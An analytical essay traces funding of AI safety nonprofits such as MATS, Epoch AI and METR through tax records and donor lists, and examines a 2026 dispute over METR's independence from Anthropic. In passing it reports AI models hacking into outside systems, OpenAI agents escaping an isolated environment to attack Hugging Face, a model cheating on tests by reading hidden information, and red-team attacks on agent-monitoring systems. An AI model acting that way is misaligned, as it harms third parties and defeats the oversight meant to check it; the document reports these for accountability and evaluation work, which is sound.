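Anthropic's prospectus shows in one document who owns the company, who votes and who makes appointments. Nonprofits don't file anything similar, so analysts have to combine tax returns, grant databases and whatever the nonprofits publish to find out who funds them. MATS, a training programme, and Epoch AI, a research institute, are useful cases because both publish donor lists that can be compared with official records.

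Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of both MATS and Epoch AI, but its share of MATS's 2024 funding could be anywhere from 65% to 92%, depending on how the analyst counts.

### What tax returns contain

American charities file an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and anyone can read it. It gives the charity's income, spending, directors and senior salaries. Schedule I lists the charity's grants of more than $5,000 to American organisations. Schedule L covers dealings with insiders, such as a loan to a director or a contract with a director's company, so it can reveal ties that grant databases miss. Charities also report their largest donors to the IRS, but the public copy leaves out the names, so an analyst who wants to know who funded a charity has to search the returns of possible donors.

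Private foundations such as Good Ventures file Form 990-PF, which lists the grants a foundation paid that year, those it has promised for later years, and its investments.

Returns are due four and a half months after the financial year ends, and charities can get a six-month extension. If a funder's financial year starts in July, a payment it made in July 2025 might not appear until May 2027. The smallest charities file only Form 990-N, an electronic postcard with no accounts. ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a search tool for returns, leaves out these filings.

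### MATS before and after independence

MATS's *Financial Transparency* includes its 2023 return, which is a postcard. MATS was already running, but under a fiscal sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and manages money for a project that has no charitable status of its own.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was also supporting the programme through other organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records $245,000 to Conjecture, a London AI start-up, in April 2023. AI Safety Support, another nonprofit, received $1,240,840 that June, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0*, and $732,631 in November, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)*. Sometime after June 2023, Open Philanthropy also recommended $2,641,368 to BERI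 for MATS. These four awards total about $4.9 million, and a search limited to grants to an organisation called MATS would miss all of them.

MATS has listed its own donations since it became independent in 2024. The table shows how the largest funder's share changes with the method of counting:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cash donations | $6.2 million | $20.9 million |
| Largest giver according to tax records | Silicon Valley Community Foundation, 65% | National Philanthropic Trust, 57% |
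| Gifts that MATS attributes to Coefficient Giving | 65% | 74% |
| The same, plus gifts from Good Ventures | 65% | 96% |
| The same, plus gifts from BERI | 89% | 98% |

The last row is an upper limit, because BERI may have passed on money from other donors. But the $1.5 million that BERI sent MATS in the first half of 2024 was probably part of the $2.64 million grant, so 89% is more realistic than 65% for that year.

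Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records a further grant of $2,381,609 to AI Safety Support in May 2024, which does not appear on MATS's list. Counting it as funding for the programme raises the 2024 share to 92%.

### Donor-advised funds

Tax records list the wrong giver for most of Coefficient Giving's money to MATS because it went through donor-advised funds. A donor puts money into an account at a public charity (the sponsor), takes the tax deduction, and later recommends grants from the account. The sponsor legally owns the money, so it is listed as the giver. Its Schedule I lists the recipient and the amount, but not whose account the grant came from.

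In 2025, Coefficient Giving sent MATS $11.8 million through National Philanthropic Trust and $3.6 million through Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund also sent MATS $289,000 through Silicon Valley Community Foundation. An analyst with only the tax records would therefore combine the money both funders sent through Silicon Valley Community Foundation and attribute it to the foundation, which probably had no view on AI safety.

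Good Ventures' tax returns are not much more informative. The 2025 return should show the $4.6 million that Good Ventures gave MATS directly, which is less than a quarter of what MATS received that year from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving combined. The 2024 return should show no grant to MATS, although Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* lists a $660,000 grant from December 2024, which MATS recorded as arriving through Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A foundation's website and its tax return can therefore give different totals even when both are correct.

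MATS's list names no donor for the $50,000 from Schwab Charitable or the $44,000 from Vanguard Charitable, both of which sponsor donor-advised funds. It also does not identify the owners of the accounts that Coefficient Giving used. They are probably Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but Coefficient Giving also works with other donors. The 96% is therefore best read as the share of the money that Coefficient Giving directed, rather than the share that came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

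### Matching awards to payments

Combining a grant database with a recipient's own list risks counting the same money twice. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $3,382,029 in June 2024. MATS lists $3,000,000 that month and $382,029 in November, which add up to the same amount.

Other awards are harder to match. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* lists $2,321,550 for March 2025, but no payment or combination of payments on MATS's list matches that amount. The award may be part of one of the larger payments that followed.

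AI companies have direct but small ties to MATS. Anthropic gave MATS credits worth about $35,000 in 2024, and Google gave it credits worth about $100,000 in 2025. Each gift was worth less than 1% of MATS's cash donations that year. In 2026, OpenAI gave MATS about $120,000 worth of access to ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool.

Commercial summaries of tax data can introduce errors. Impala's *MATS Research Inc*, which includes an AI-written summary, puts MATS's 2024 revenue at $6.3 million, close to the total on MATS's list, but also says that no funder provided half of it. Silicon Valley Community Foundation provided about 65%, regardless of whose money it was.

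### Epoch AI's gifts and its clients

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more since 2022. Adding them up by year gives:

| Year | Listed gifts | From Coefficient Giving | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.96 million | $1.96 million | 100% |
| 2023 | $7.21 million | $7.11 million | 99% |
| 2024 | $4.21 million | $4.13 million | 98% |
| 2025 | $9.96 million | $8.57 million | 86% |
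| 2026, to October | $26.72 million | $26.07 million | 98% |

These shares are slightly too high because the list omits smaller gifts and gives no amount for a 2025 gift from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Tallinn is the second-largest donor, listed once under his own name and twice as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His gifts total about $1.2 million, or 2.5% of the listed total.

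The yearly figures also depend on how grants are dated. Epoch dates one grant of $4,132,488 to April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates a grant of the same amount to February 2025 and describes it as covering two years. Using the later date would reduce Coefficient Giving's share in 2024 from 98% to zero and raise its share in 2025 from 86% to 90%. Its share over the whole period is 96% on either date, so that figure is much safer to quote. The 2026 total includes a single award of $22.7 million that may also cover several years, so it is not a good guide to Epoch's annual budget.

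Epoch also does paid work for clients but doesn't publish how much they pay. Its clients include Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, which paid for work on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Others are the British government, the EU's AI Office, investment firms and METR, whose donors are central to the 2026 dispute over its independence. Epoch may omit jobs worth less than $30,000 from its disclosures.

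Epoch says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. If that was true in 2025, Coefficient Giving provided between 43% and 86% of its total income. The laboratories' share is probably much smaller, but a company that pays for a benchmark that will be used to test its own models has a more specific interest in the work than a donor giving general support. Epoch also invests in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

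Epoch's 2024 tax return is of little help here. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, which reproduces the return, puts Epoch's revenue at only $180,010, against $4.2 million in listed gifts. This was the corporation's first return. Epoch had previously relied on a fiscal sponsor, the research charity Rethink Priorities, which presumably still received most of Epoch's money.

The return shows that Epoch earned $100,000 from services that year, and that the public support test excluded $95,000. For a charity this small, the test excludes whatever a single client pays above $5,000, so one client must have paid the whole $100,000, although the return does not identify it. The return also lists Thomas Davidson as vice president, presumably the Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy whom Epoch listed as an adviser when it launched in 2022. That would tie Epoch to its main funder beyond the grants,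 though an analyst would have to check whether he still worked at Open Philanthropy in 2024.

### The other public records

These are the main records for tracing money and people in AI safety:

| Record | What it contains | Delay | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 990, with Schedules I and L | A US charity's finances, directors, grants and dealings with insiders | Up to 10½ months after the financial year | Donors' names; owners of donor-advised funds |
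| Form 990-PF | A private foundation's grants and investments | The same | Grants through donor-advised funds |
| Coefficient Giving's database | Grants it has recommended | Usually months | Grants it does not publish; actual payment dates |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's list | Recommended grants, by round | Results in September to November for applications in spring and summer | Tallinn's other gifts |
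| Long-Term Future Fund reports | Small grants, often to individuals | Currently long overdue | Recent grants |
| UK company and charity registers | Directors or trustees, accounts, and who controls a company | Nine months for most private companies, ten for charities | Most donors; small companies' income |
| Filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission | Large shareholders and directors of listed companies | Days to months | Small stakes; most private companies |
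| Volunteer datasets | Donations or job histories that volunteers have collected | Irregular | Anything nobody has entered |

The Long-Term Future Fund, which began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, is a particular loss because grants to individuals are hard to find elsewhere. The UK registers will matter more as American groups expand into Britain. MATS now has a British company whose only member is the American charity, so its accounts will show British spending but probably not who originally gave the money. Campaign-finance records cover political donations and are more useful for studying industry groups.

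The two best-known volunteer datasets are the Donations List Website, which records individual gifts, and AI Watch, which records who has worked where, with dates and sources. A job listed in AI Watch without an end date may be current, or it may have ended without anyone updating the entry.

*Funding chains in the x-risk/AI safety ecosystem*, by the GitHub user riceissa, uses the Donations List Website to map who funds whom. The code keeps about 30 hand-picked names and draws one line for each funder and recipient pair, regardless of the number or size of gifts. When someone asked why the Lifeboat Foundation was missing, another user replied that the website did not track it. The code was last active in 2020, before Epoch existed. A newer map made in the same way would also leave out any organization that the website did not track or the mapmaker did not pick.

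### How concentrated is the money?

The best current estimate of AI safety funding comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum that compares the main grantmakers. It attributes $400 million in 2025 to Coefficient Giving, $60 million to the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, $35 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $30 million to Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit. Smaller funders bring the total to about $550 million, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for about 73%.

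The digest projects that Coefficient Giving will give $1 billion of roughly $1.8 billion in 2026, or 56%. Most of the change comes from Longview, projected to move $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, projected to give $250 million after giving nothing to AI safety in 2025.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration. By the digest's figures, the field had the equivalent of about 1.8 funders in 2025 and will have about 2.7 in 2026.

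These figures are rough. They leave out Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants, which would raise its share, and they count some money twice, because one funder sometimes gives through another. For example, Lightcone Commons has its own row in the table, but it adds little independent money because it is a new grantmaker whose first funding comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others.

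The estimate also leaves out government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety research. If companies and governments together spent another $550 million in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to about 36%. This may partly explain why *Who Funds the Watchdogs* arrived at only 30 to 40%, though its inconsistent totals make the two estimates difficult to compare. The narrower total is appropriate for asking who keeps independent nonprofits going, but company spending should be included when asking who pays for safety research in general.

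Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Open Philanthropy had given the field a cumulative $330 million by 2023, less than the digest's estimate for 2025 alone. They call Open Philanthropy the field's main grantmaker but do not calculate its share. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, the ratings nonprofit whose main funder is Tallinn, so he also has a tie to the network he describes.

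### How funding could narrow a field

A funder can make a field more uniform without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a field is evenly divided between people who want to halt AI development and people who want to make it safer as it advances, and its only large funder is twice as likely to support the second group. After one round of grants, the ratio of the first group to the second is 1 to 2. If grantees then train newcomers who share their views, and the funder's preference stays the same, the ratio becomes 1 to 4 after the second round and 1 to 8 after the third, so the first group shrinks from half of the field to a ninth. A second funder of the same size with the opposite preference would cancel the effect, so it depends on funding being concentrated.

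Campos and Schiff describe conditions that could make a funder's preferences matter more in AI safety than in other fields. The early field had no degrees or established careers, so funders had to back people without the usual evidence of ability. Catastrophes are also rare, so funders get little feedback on whether their grants worked and have to rely on indirect indicators that often depend on their own views about strategy.

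The field's history is consistent with this. In 2015 and 2016, influence began to shift from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers thought it extremely difficult to make advanced AI safe, to a less pessimistic group. That group included Holden Karnofsky, who was leading Open Philanthropy as it became the main funder. But AI systems were also becoming capable enough for researchers to run useful experiments on them, which would have favoured the new group anyway.

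The funders do support some people who disagree with them. Open Philanthropy's money helped to sustain MIRI. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, although his funding priorities include speed limits on AI and off-switches. Epoch reports that its staff are split on whether AI progress will be good for the world, even though almost all its listed gifts come from one grantmaker. But the funders could still have a two-to-one preference for people who agree with them and fund plenty of dissenters.

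Another reply is that the grantees would have held the same views without the money. Campos and Schiff trace the field's culture to transhumanist and rationalist communities active well before Open Philanthropy started its AI programme in 2016. They link that culture to Lazar and Nelson's criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". This is a good reply to the claim that grants changed people's minds, but a weaker one to the claim about selection, which concerns who can afford to work on AI safety full-time.

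Testing these explanations would require data on people who did not get funding. An analyst could record applicants' views before a decision, then follow those who narrowly succeeded and those who narrowly failed. If the two groups began with similar views and later diverged, the money probably influenced them. If successful applicants overall already held different views from unsuccessful ones, and the unsuccessful ones tended to leave the field, selection is the better explanation. If neither happened, the second reply would be right.

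Funders rarely publish their rejections. Coefficient Giving also finds most of its grantees through its own research, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, so many grants may have no rejected applicants to study. MATS chooses its trainees from applicants, so it would be a more practical place to study rejections.

The arrival of new donors in 2026 is a weaker test. If concentrated funding has been holding back some views, groups that hold them should grow faster as Coefficient Giving's share of funding falls. But new donors have preferences too. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it might be even less likely than Coefficient Giving to fund people who want AI development to stop.

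## The 2026 dispute over METR's independence from Anthropic

METR's donors have drawn more scrutiny than those of MATS or Epoch AI because METR evaluates companies in which some AI safety donors own shares. In September 2026 Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement that gave METR access to its employees and internal transcripts, as Protos reported. METR was to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems. On 12 September Dario Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked every frontier AI company to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He named METR as an example and committed Anthropic to giving this access whether or not its rivals did.

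Kevin Bass published his post two days later. He wrote that METR could not afford to see Anthropic fail, that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll", and that Congress should investigate. By 19 September nearly six million people had viewed the post, according to *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who has long dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe, had reposted it.

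The *New York Post* focused on personal connections, and a hostile Blaze Media article, *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), repeats its main points. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose head, Paul Christiano, had worked and lived with Amodei. METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, was close to effective altruism as a student, and its chief scientist and several other staff came from the University of Oxford. The Oxford point is very weak, since thousands of people with no interest in AI safety also study or work there.

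The tie through Christiano was stronger than this account suggests. In September 2023, Anthropic named him a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect the company's directors. METR was part of the organisation he led until that December, so the two roles overlapped for about three months. This was a board interlock in the broad sense, but it ended almost three years before the dispute.

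### Following the money from Anthropic to METR

Bass's claim is a chain. Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, Good Ventures funds Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving supports METR.

Moskovitz has said that his Anthropic shares "are entirely in our foundation", but the size of the holding is an estimate. According to Protos, *Forbes* valued it at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at up to 0.8% of the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, which would make a 0.8% stake worth $7.7 billion. Bass wrote that the stock was worth "more than $7.7 billion", treating the maximum estimate as a minimum.

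Bass also wrote that the stock makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets. It lists hundreds of public stocks by name but groups private holdings under general headings, so Anthropic does not appear. Because these filings are published slowly, the $10.1 billion probably dates from before the shares arrived in early 2025. Adding $7.7 billion for the shares brings the total to $17.8 billion, of which Anthropic would be 43%. After Anthropic listed in November at about $2 trillion, an unsold 0.8% would have been worth $16 billion, or 61% of the total. Bass's statement was therefore probably wrong when he made it but may be true now.

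Coefficient Giving recommends grants and Good Ventures pays for most of them, an arrangement that is well documented. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied to Bass that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. This is correct but doesn't matter much to the argument, because a higher share price still gives Coefficient Giving more money to direct.

The chain is weakest between Coefficient Giving and METR. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is among the supporters METR lists on its website. The list includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, the British government's AI Security Institute and several individuals. Coefficient Giving funded ARC in 2022, when METR was still a team there, but a grant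 to a former parent four years earlier is weak evidence of where METR's income comes from in 2026.

The list ends with "many others", so a source missing from it may still have given money. Some of Moskovitz's money could also have reached METR indirectly. METR receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and by Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform. These combine gifts from many donors, so outsiders can't tell whose money paid for a particular grant. The Audacious Project, which also brings several donors together, raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

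On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its list of supporters gives no amounts, so it doesn't show who provided most of the money. Protos doubled the total to get "annualized" commitments of $142 million, but this figure is not useful because commitments may cover several years and one good half-year of fundraising does not imply another.

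Coefficient Giving and METR are also connected through Ajeya Cotra, who worked for years at Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy and is now on METR's technical staff. This is evidence of contact, and perhaps of a shared outlook, but it does not make METR's budget depend on Anthropic's shares.

Bass's chain is much better supported for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which he accuses of spreading fear of AI through articles in *TIME*, *Science* and other publications. He treats METR and Tarbell as equally dependent, but only Tarbell's dependence is documented. Protos found two grants to Tarbell, totaling $3.7 million, in Coefficient Giving's database. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving had supplied most of its funding as of 2025, and says that donors have no control over its reporting.

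### Why a path is not a flow

In network analysis, a path is a series of ties that leads from one node to another, and a flow is something that moves along it, such as money, information or instructions. A path requires only that the ties exist, but money can flow from one end to the other only if every tie carries money in the same direction and at a time when the next recipient can pass it on.

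Anthropic's tie to Good Ventures doesn't meet this condition. When Moskovitz invested in 2021, the money went from him to Anthropic. A rise in the share price increases the value of his foundation's holdings, but Anthropic pays the foundation nothing unless it issues a dividend or buys back shares. If Good Ventures sold its shares and gave METR every dollar, the money would come from whoever bought the shares. The word "payroll" is therefore wrong, even if every other link in the chain is sound.

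Bass could reply that METR doesn't need to receive money from Anthropic to care about Anthropic's share price, as long as it believes its donors will give more when the price is high. This is a reasonable argument, but it makes the size of the effect important, and path length doesn't measure that. A path has the same number of steps whether it carries 1% of METR's income or all of it. If Anthropic stock were 43% of Good Ventures' assets and Good Ventures supplied a tenth of METR's income, about 4% of METR's income would trace back to the stock.

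### What METR would lose if the stock halved

The effect of a fall in Anthropic's share price on METR's income is roughly

percentage fall in income = fall in price × a × p × m

where a is Anthropic's share of Good Ventures' assets, p is how far the foundation's giving follows its assets, and m is the share of METR's income that comes from Good Ventures by any route. Suppose that the price halves and that p is 1, so that a foundation with a tenth less money gives a tenth less. Nobody has published m, so the table tries several values:

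| Share of METR's income from Good Ventures | Fall in income if Anthropic is 43% of Good Ventures' assets | Fall if it is 61% |
|---|---|---|
| None, as METR's donor list implies | 0% | 0% |
| 10%, for example through pooled funds | 2% | 3% |
| 50% | 11% | 15% |
| 100% | 22% | 31% |

A 2% fall in commitments of $71 million is about $1.5 million. Even if Good Ventures secretly paid for half of METR's work, METR would lose between a tenth and a sixth of its income. That would hurt METR but not close it, and donors could not easily take back what they had already paid.

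Some of these assumptions probably overstate the effect. The 43% and 61% are based on the highest estimate of the stake. American private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so their legal minimum falls when their assets do. But Good Ventures could give more than the minimum or cut other causes first. METR may also lack researchers more than money. Barnes has said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

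The estimate could also be too low, because it covers only one donor. METR's website lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round. This path from Anthropic's stock to METR is shorter than Bass's. If the fund supplied a tenth of METR's income and Tallinn's entire fortune were in Anthropic, halving Anthropic's share price would cut METR's income by about 5%, more than twice the comparable figure for Good Ventures. Other donors made their money in technology, so an industry-wide crash would affect them too.

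The effect on METR would also depend on why Anthropic's share price fell. If an accident with one of Anthropic's models halved the price, donors who worry about AI would probably give METR more. On the available evidence, METR therefore has only a small financial interest in Anthropic's success, and it could even gain from Anthropic's losses, contrary to what Bass describes.

### METR's rules on money and access

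METR had published its main funding rules before the dispute became widely known, and they cover more than payments from Anthropic. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also takes no compensation for its risk assessments, which include reviewing developers' own reports and testing their models. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

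METR also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", as METR's *Why donate?* explains. Otherwise it could take money from Anthropic's staff, who have promised to give away billions of dollars. METR was once open to gifts from individual employees, within limits.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in the assessments they affect. METR also discloses that AI companies give it free use of their models ("significant free tokens"), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

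Free tokens are the most direct transfer from Anthropic to METR, and Bass's chain leaves them out. Without them, METR would have to buy tokens or do less testing. Its website does not give their value, though MATS has published the value of the much smaller credits it received. METR could do the same, and could also publish the size of its largest gifts and ask pooled funds who contributed to them, though some donors might object. METR sorts information about funding and its relationships with laboratories into six levels, from public to highly restricted, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). That may be sensible for an organisation that handles company secrets, but it means outsiders have to take METR's independence partly on trust.

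### The standard for financial auditors

SE Gyges argues that METR lacks independence and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. These criticisms do not depend on who funds METR. On independence, Gyges applies the standard for accountants who audit companies, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict. Based on METR's own disclosure of its staff's social ties to AI companies, Gyges concludes that METR would probably have to step aside.

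The independence standard for auditors of listed American companies comes mainly from the Securities and Exchange Commission. An auditor fails it if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge the client impartially. Specific rules also bar auditors from owning shares in a client, require the partner in charge to hand over the audit after five years, and usually make members of the audit team wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client. Personal relationships can also breach the standard. In 2016 the Commission penalised Ernst & Young because one partner had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer and another had become too close a friend of a client's finance chief.

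METR's own test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment less, which is almost the same as the test for auditors. But METR allows a conflict to continue if it discloses it, while an auditor normally has to remove the conflict or give up the work. An accountant in job talks with an audit client, as the METR evaluator was with Anthropic, would have had to leave the audit team.

METR's rules on payment are stricter than those for auditors. Companies choose and pay their auditors, often for decades, which gives auditors an incentive to keep clients happy that regulators have never managed to remove. METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses. People who see money as a greater threat to judgement than friendship should therefore prefer METR's arrangement to the auditors', and vice versa.

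Personal ties can also extend to the people who write the documents under review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of Anthropic's models causing catastrophic harm through sabotage to be very low but not negligible. Holden Karnofsky was one of its four authors, and METR assessed the report in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This would be a conflict only if METR's reviewers were close to Karnofsky, but the two organisations' circles overlap so much that a reader would want to know whether they were.

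The full standard would be hard to apply in such a small field, because excluding everyone with friends at Anthropic might leave nobody competent to do the work. METR could still use a narrower rule that kept people with close ties to a company from assessing it but let them work on others. METR lists only 25 technical staff apart from its leadership, so it would find this harder than a large accounting firm does.

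METR has been cautious about calling its work an audit. After its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* denied that METR had meant to claim to have audited anything "or to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability". METR wanted to develop methods that governments or other auditors could use. Gyges's criticism is therefore directed more at Amodei, who compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Banks cannot remove those supervisors, whereas Anthropic's promise to METR is voluntary.

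### How METR has treated Anthropic and OpenAI

If Bass is right, METR should be gentler with Anthropic than with its rivals, and should have become gentler as the shares rose in value. METR does similar work for OpenAI, in which Good Ventures has no known stake, so its published work allows a rough comparison:

| Type of work | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents | March 2026: three weeks, one METR employee, "several novel vulnerabilities" | October 2026: three weeks, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, "a number of novel vulnerabilities" |
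| Testing a model before release | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
| Reviewing the company's own safety work | Five reviews of risk reports, October 2025 to November 2026 | One review of methods used to test its open models, October 2025 |
| Investigating incidents | Four break-ins, under the agreement of September 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026 |

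The tests of monitoring systems are the closest to a fair comparison. METR spent the same time on each company and found new weaknesses at both. But METR didn't report in its summaries how serious the weaknesses were, and the OpenAI test came seven months later with a second tester, so small differences in how METR treated the companies could go unnoticed.

METR's most damaging findings have been about OpenAI. METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Business Standard repeats a Business Insider report that METR caught an unreleased OpenAI model cheating on difficult tests by reading hidden information. This pattern could reflect bias toward Anthropic or worse incidents at OpenAI. METR's findings on Anthropic's four break-ins will be a better test of bias, because the break-ins involve the same kind of misconduct as the attack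 on Hugging Face.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are more useful for testing the claim about share prices. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page report covers the dangers of misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the part on misalignment on 20 October and the part on automated research on 5 November. Anthropic listed its shares two weeks after the second review. An evaluator that wanted to protect the share price would have had the most reason to be lenient in those weeks.

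METR was not especially lenient toward Anthropic. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the October review in a heading: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low." The criticism of the methods is some evidence against Bass's position. The verdict carries less weight, because Anthropic had already raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", so METR could agree without calling the company too optimistic. The risk may also really be low, but nobody has an independent measurement to compare with METR's verdict, so the reviews can't settle whether METR is biased.

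METR has also made it easier to see whether a company influences its reviews or quietly rewrites a report after criticism. When Anthropic revised its report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions, explained how the two reviews differed, and promised another review if the public version changed in a way that affected its opinions.

The evidence on Gyges's point about authority is less favourable to METR. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see private evidence. METR then gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public one. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. There is no reason to doubt this,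 but readers cannot check it for themselves. METR also needed the companies' permission to see the evidence.

A listed company can also dismiss its auditor, but it has to announce the change and hire another, because the law requires an audit. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could say so publicly, which would be embarrassing after Amodei's essay. That embarrassment is METR's main sanction, and it would be just as weak if Moskovitz had never invested in Anthropic.

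## Who writes papers with whom: two co-authorship studies

Much of the dispute over METR concerns who knows whom, which METR discloses only in general terms. Joint papers are easier to check because each lists its authors and date. Two recent studies used them to map AI safety, and their results seem to conflict. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that safety researchers rarely write with people in AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance. In *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), two doctoral students at Columbia University found one connected community that spans universities, companies and nonprofits.

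Both studies treat a joint paper as a sign of collaboration. Newman, in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, mapped physicists, biomedical researchers and computer scientists this way, reasoning that most co-authors know each other. He noted exceptions, such as physics papers with hundreds of authors, some of whom have never met. Author lists also omit mentors who gave advice but did not co-write the paper, and a joint paper shows only that its authors could agree on that paper.

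### From 102,329 papers to 6,442

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. The collection leaves out the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. They wrote lists of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". The keywords matched 11,831 papers.

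On a hand-labelled test set, keywords alone caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% and 56%. So Roytburg and Miller had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and reject any paper not mainly about either subject, leaving 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them.

Each paper then received a score, the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety matches is "pure" safety, one with only ethics matches is pure ethics, and the rest are mixed. Authors received a score in the same way from all their papers:

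| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

The author network contains only the 4,564 people in the last row. Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with a single paper because the results would otherwise depend on how many such authors each field has. This is reasonable, but it removes 78% of the authors and raises the share of mixed authors from 18% to 51%. Fewer than one paper in ten is mixed, so a person with one paper rarely counts as mixed, while a person with several has more chances to.

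Half of the people who published repeatedly therefore used the vocabulary of both fields, which is hard to reconcile with the "schism" that Roytburg and Miller describe. Some of them may look mixed only because the safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a paper on fair lending that mentions validation would score as partly about safety. An easy check would be to repeat the analysis with the language model's labels, which sort each paper into safety or ethics based on the whole abstract.

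### What the 83.1% counts

In the author network, 83.1% of ties join two people in the same field. The figure is 73.5% for ties that involve a safety researcher and 68.2% for ties that involve an ethics researcher. Both are lower than the overall figure because a tie between the two fields counts once in the overall figure but is included in both of the separate ones.

These three percentages also show which ties Roytburg and Miller counted. If every tie joins two safety researchers, two ethics researchers or one of each, then 73.5% and 68.2% imply that about 47 of every 100 ties are within safety, 36 are within ethics and 17 are between the two fields. The within-field ties then add up to 83.1%, which is the published figure. The count therefore excludes ties to mixed authors, who make up half of the network.

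To judge whether 83.1% is high, a reader needs to know what chance would produce. The 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors form about 2.5 million possible pairs:

- 759,528 pairs of two safety authors
- 502,503 pairs of two ethics authors
- 1,236,699 pairs with one of each

If ties fell on these pairs at random, 50.5% would be within a field, or 50.6% after adjusting for the number of ties each field has. Ties between the fields make up 17% of the total, about a third of the 49% expected by chance.

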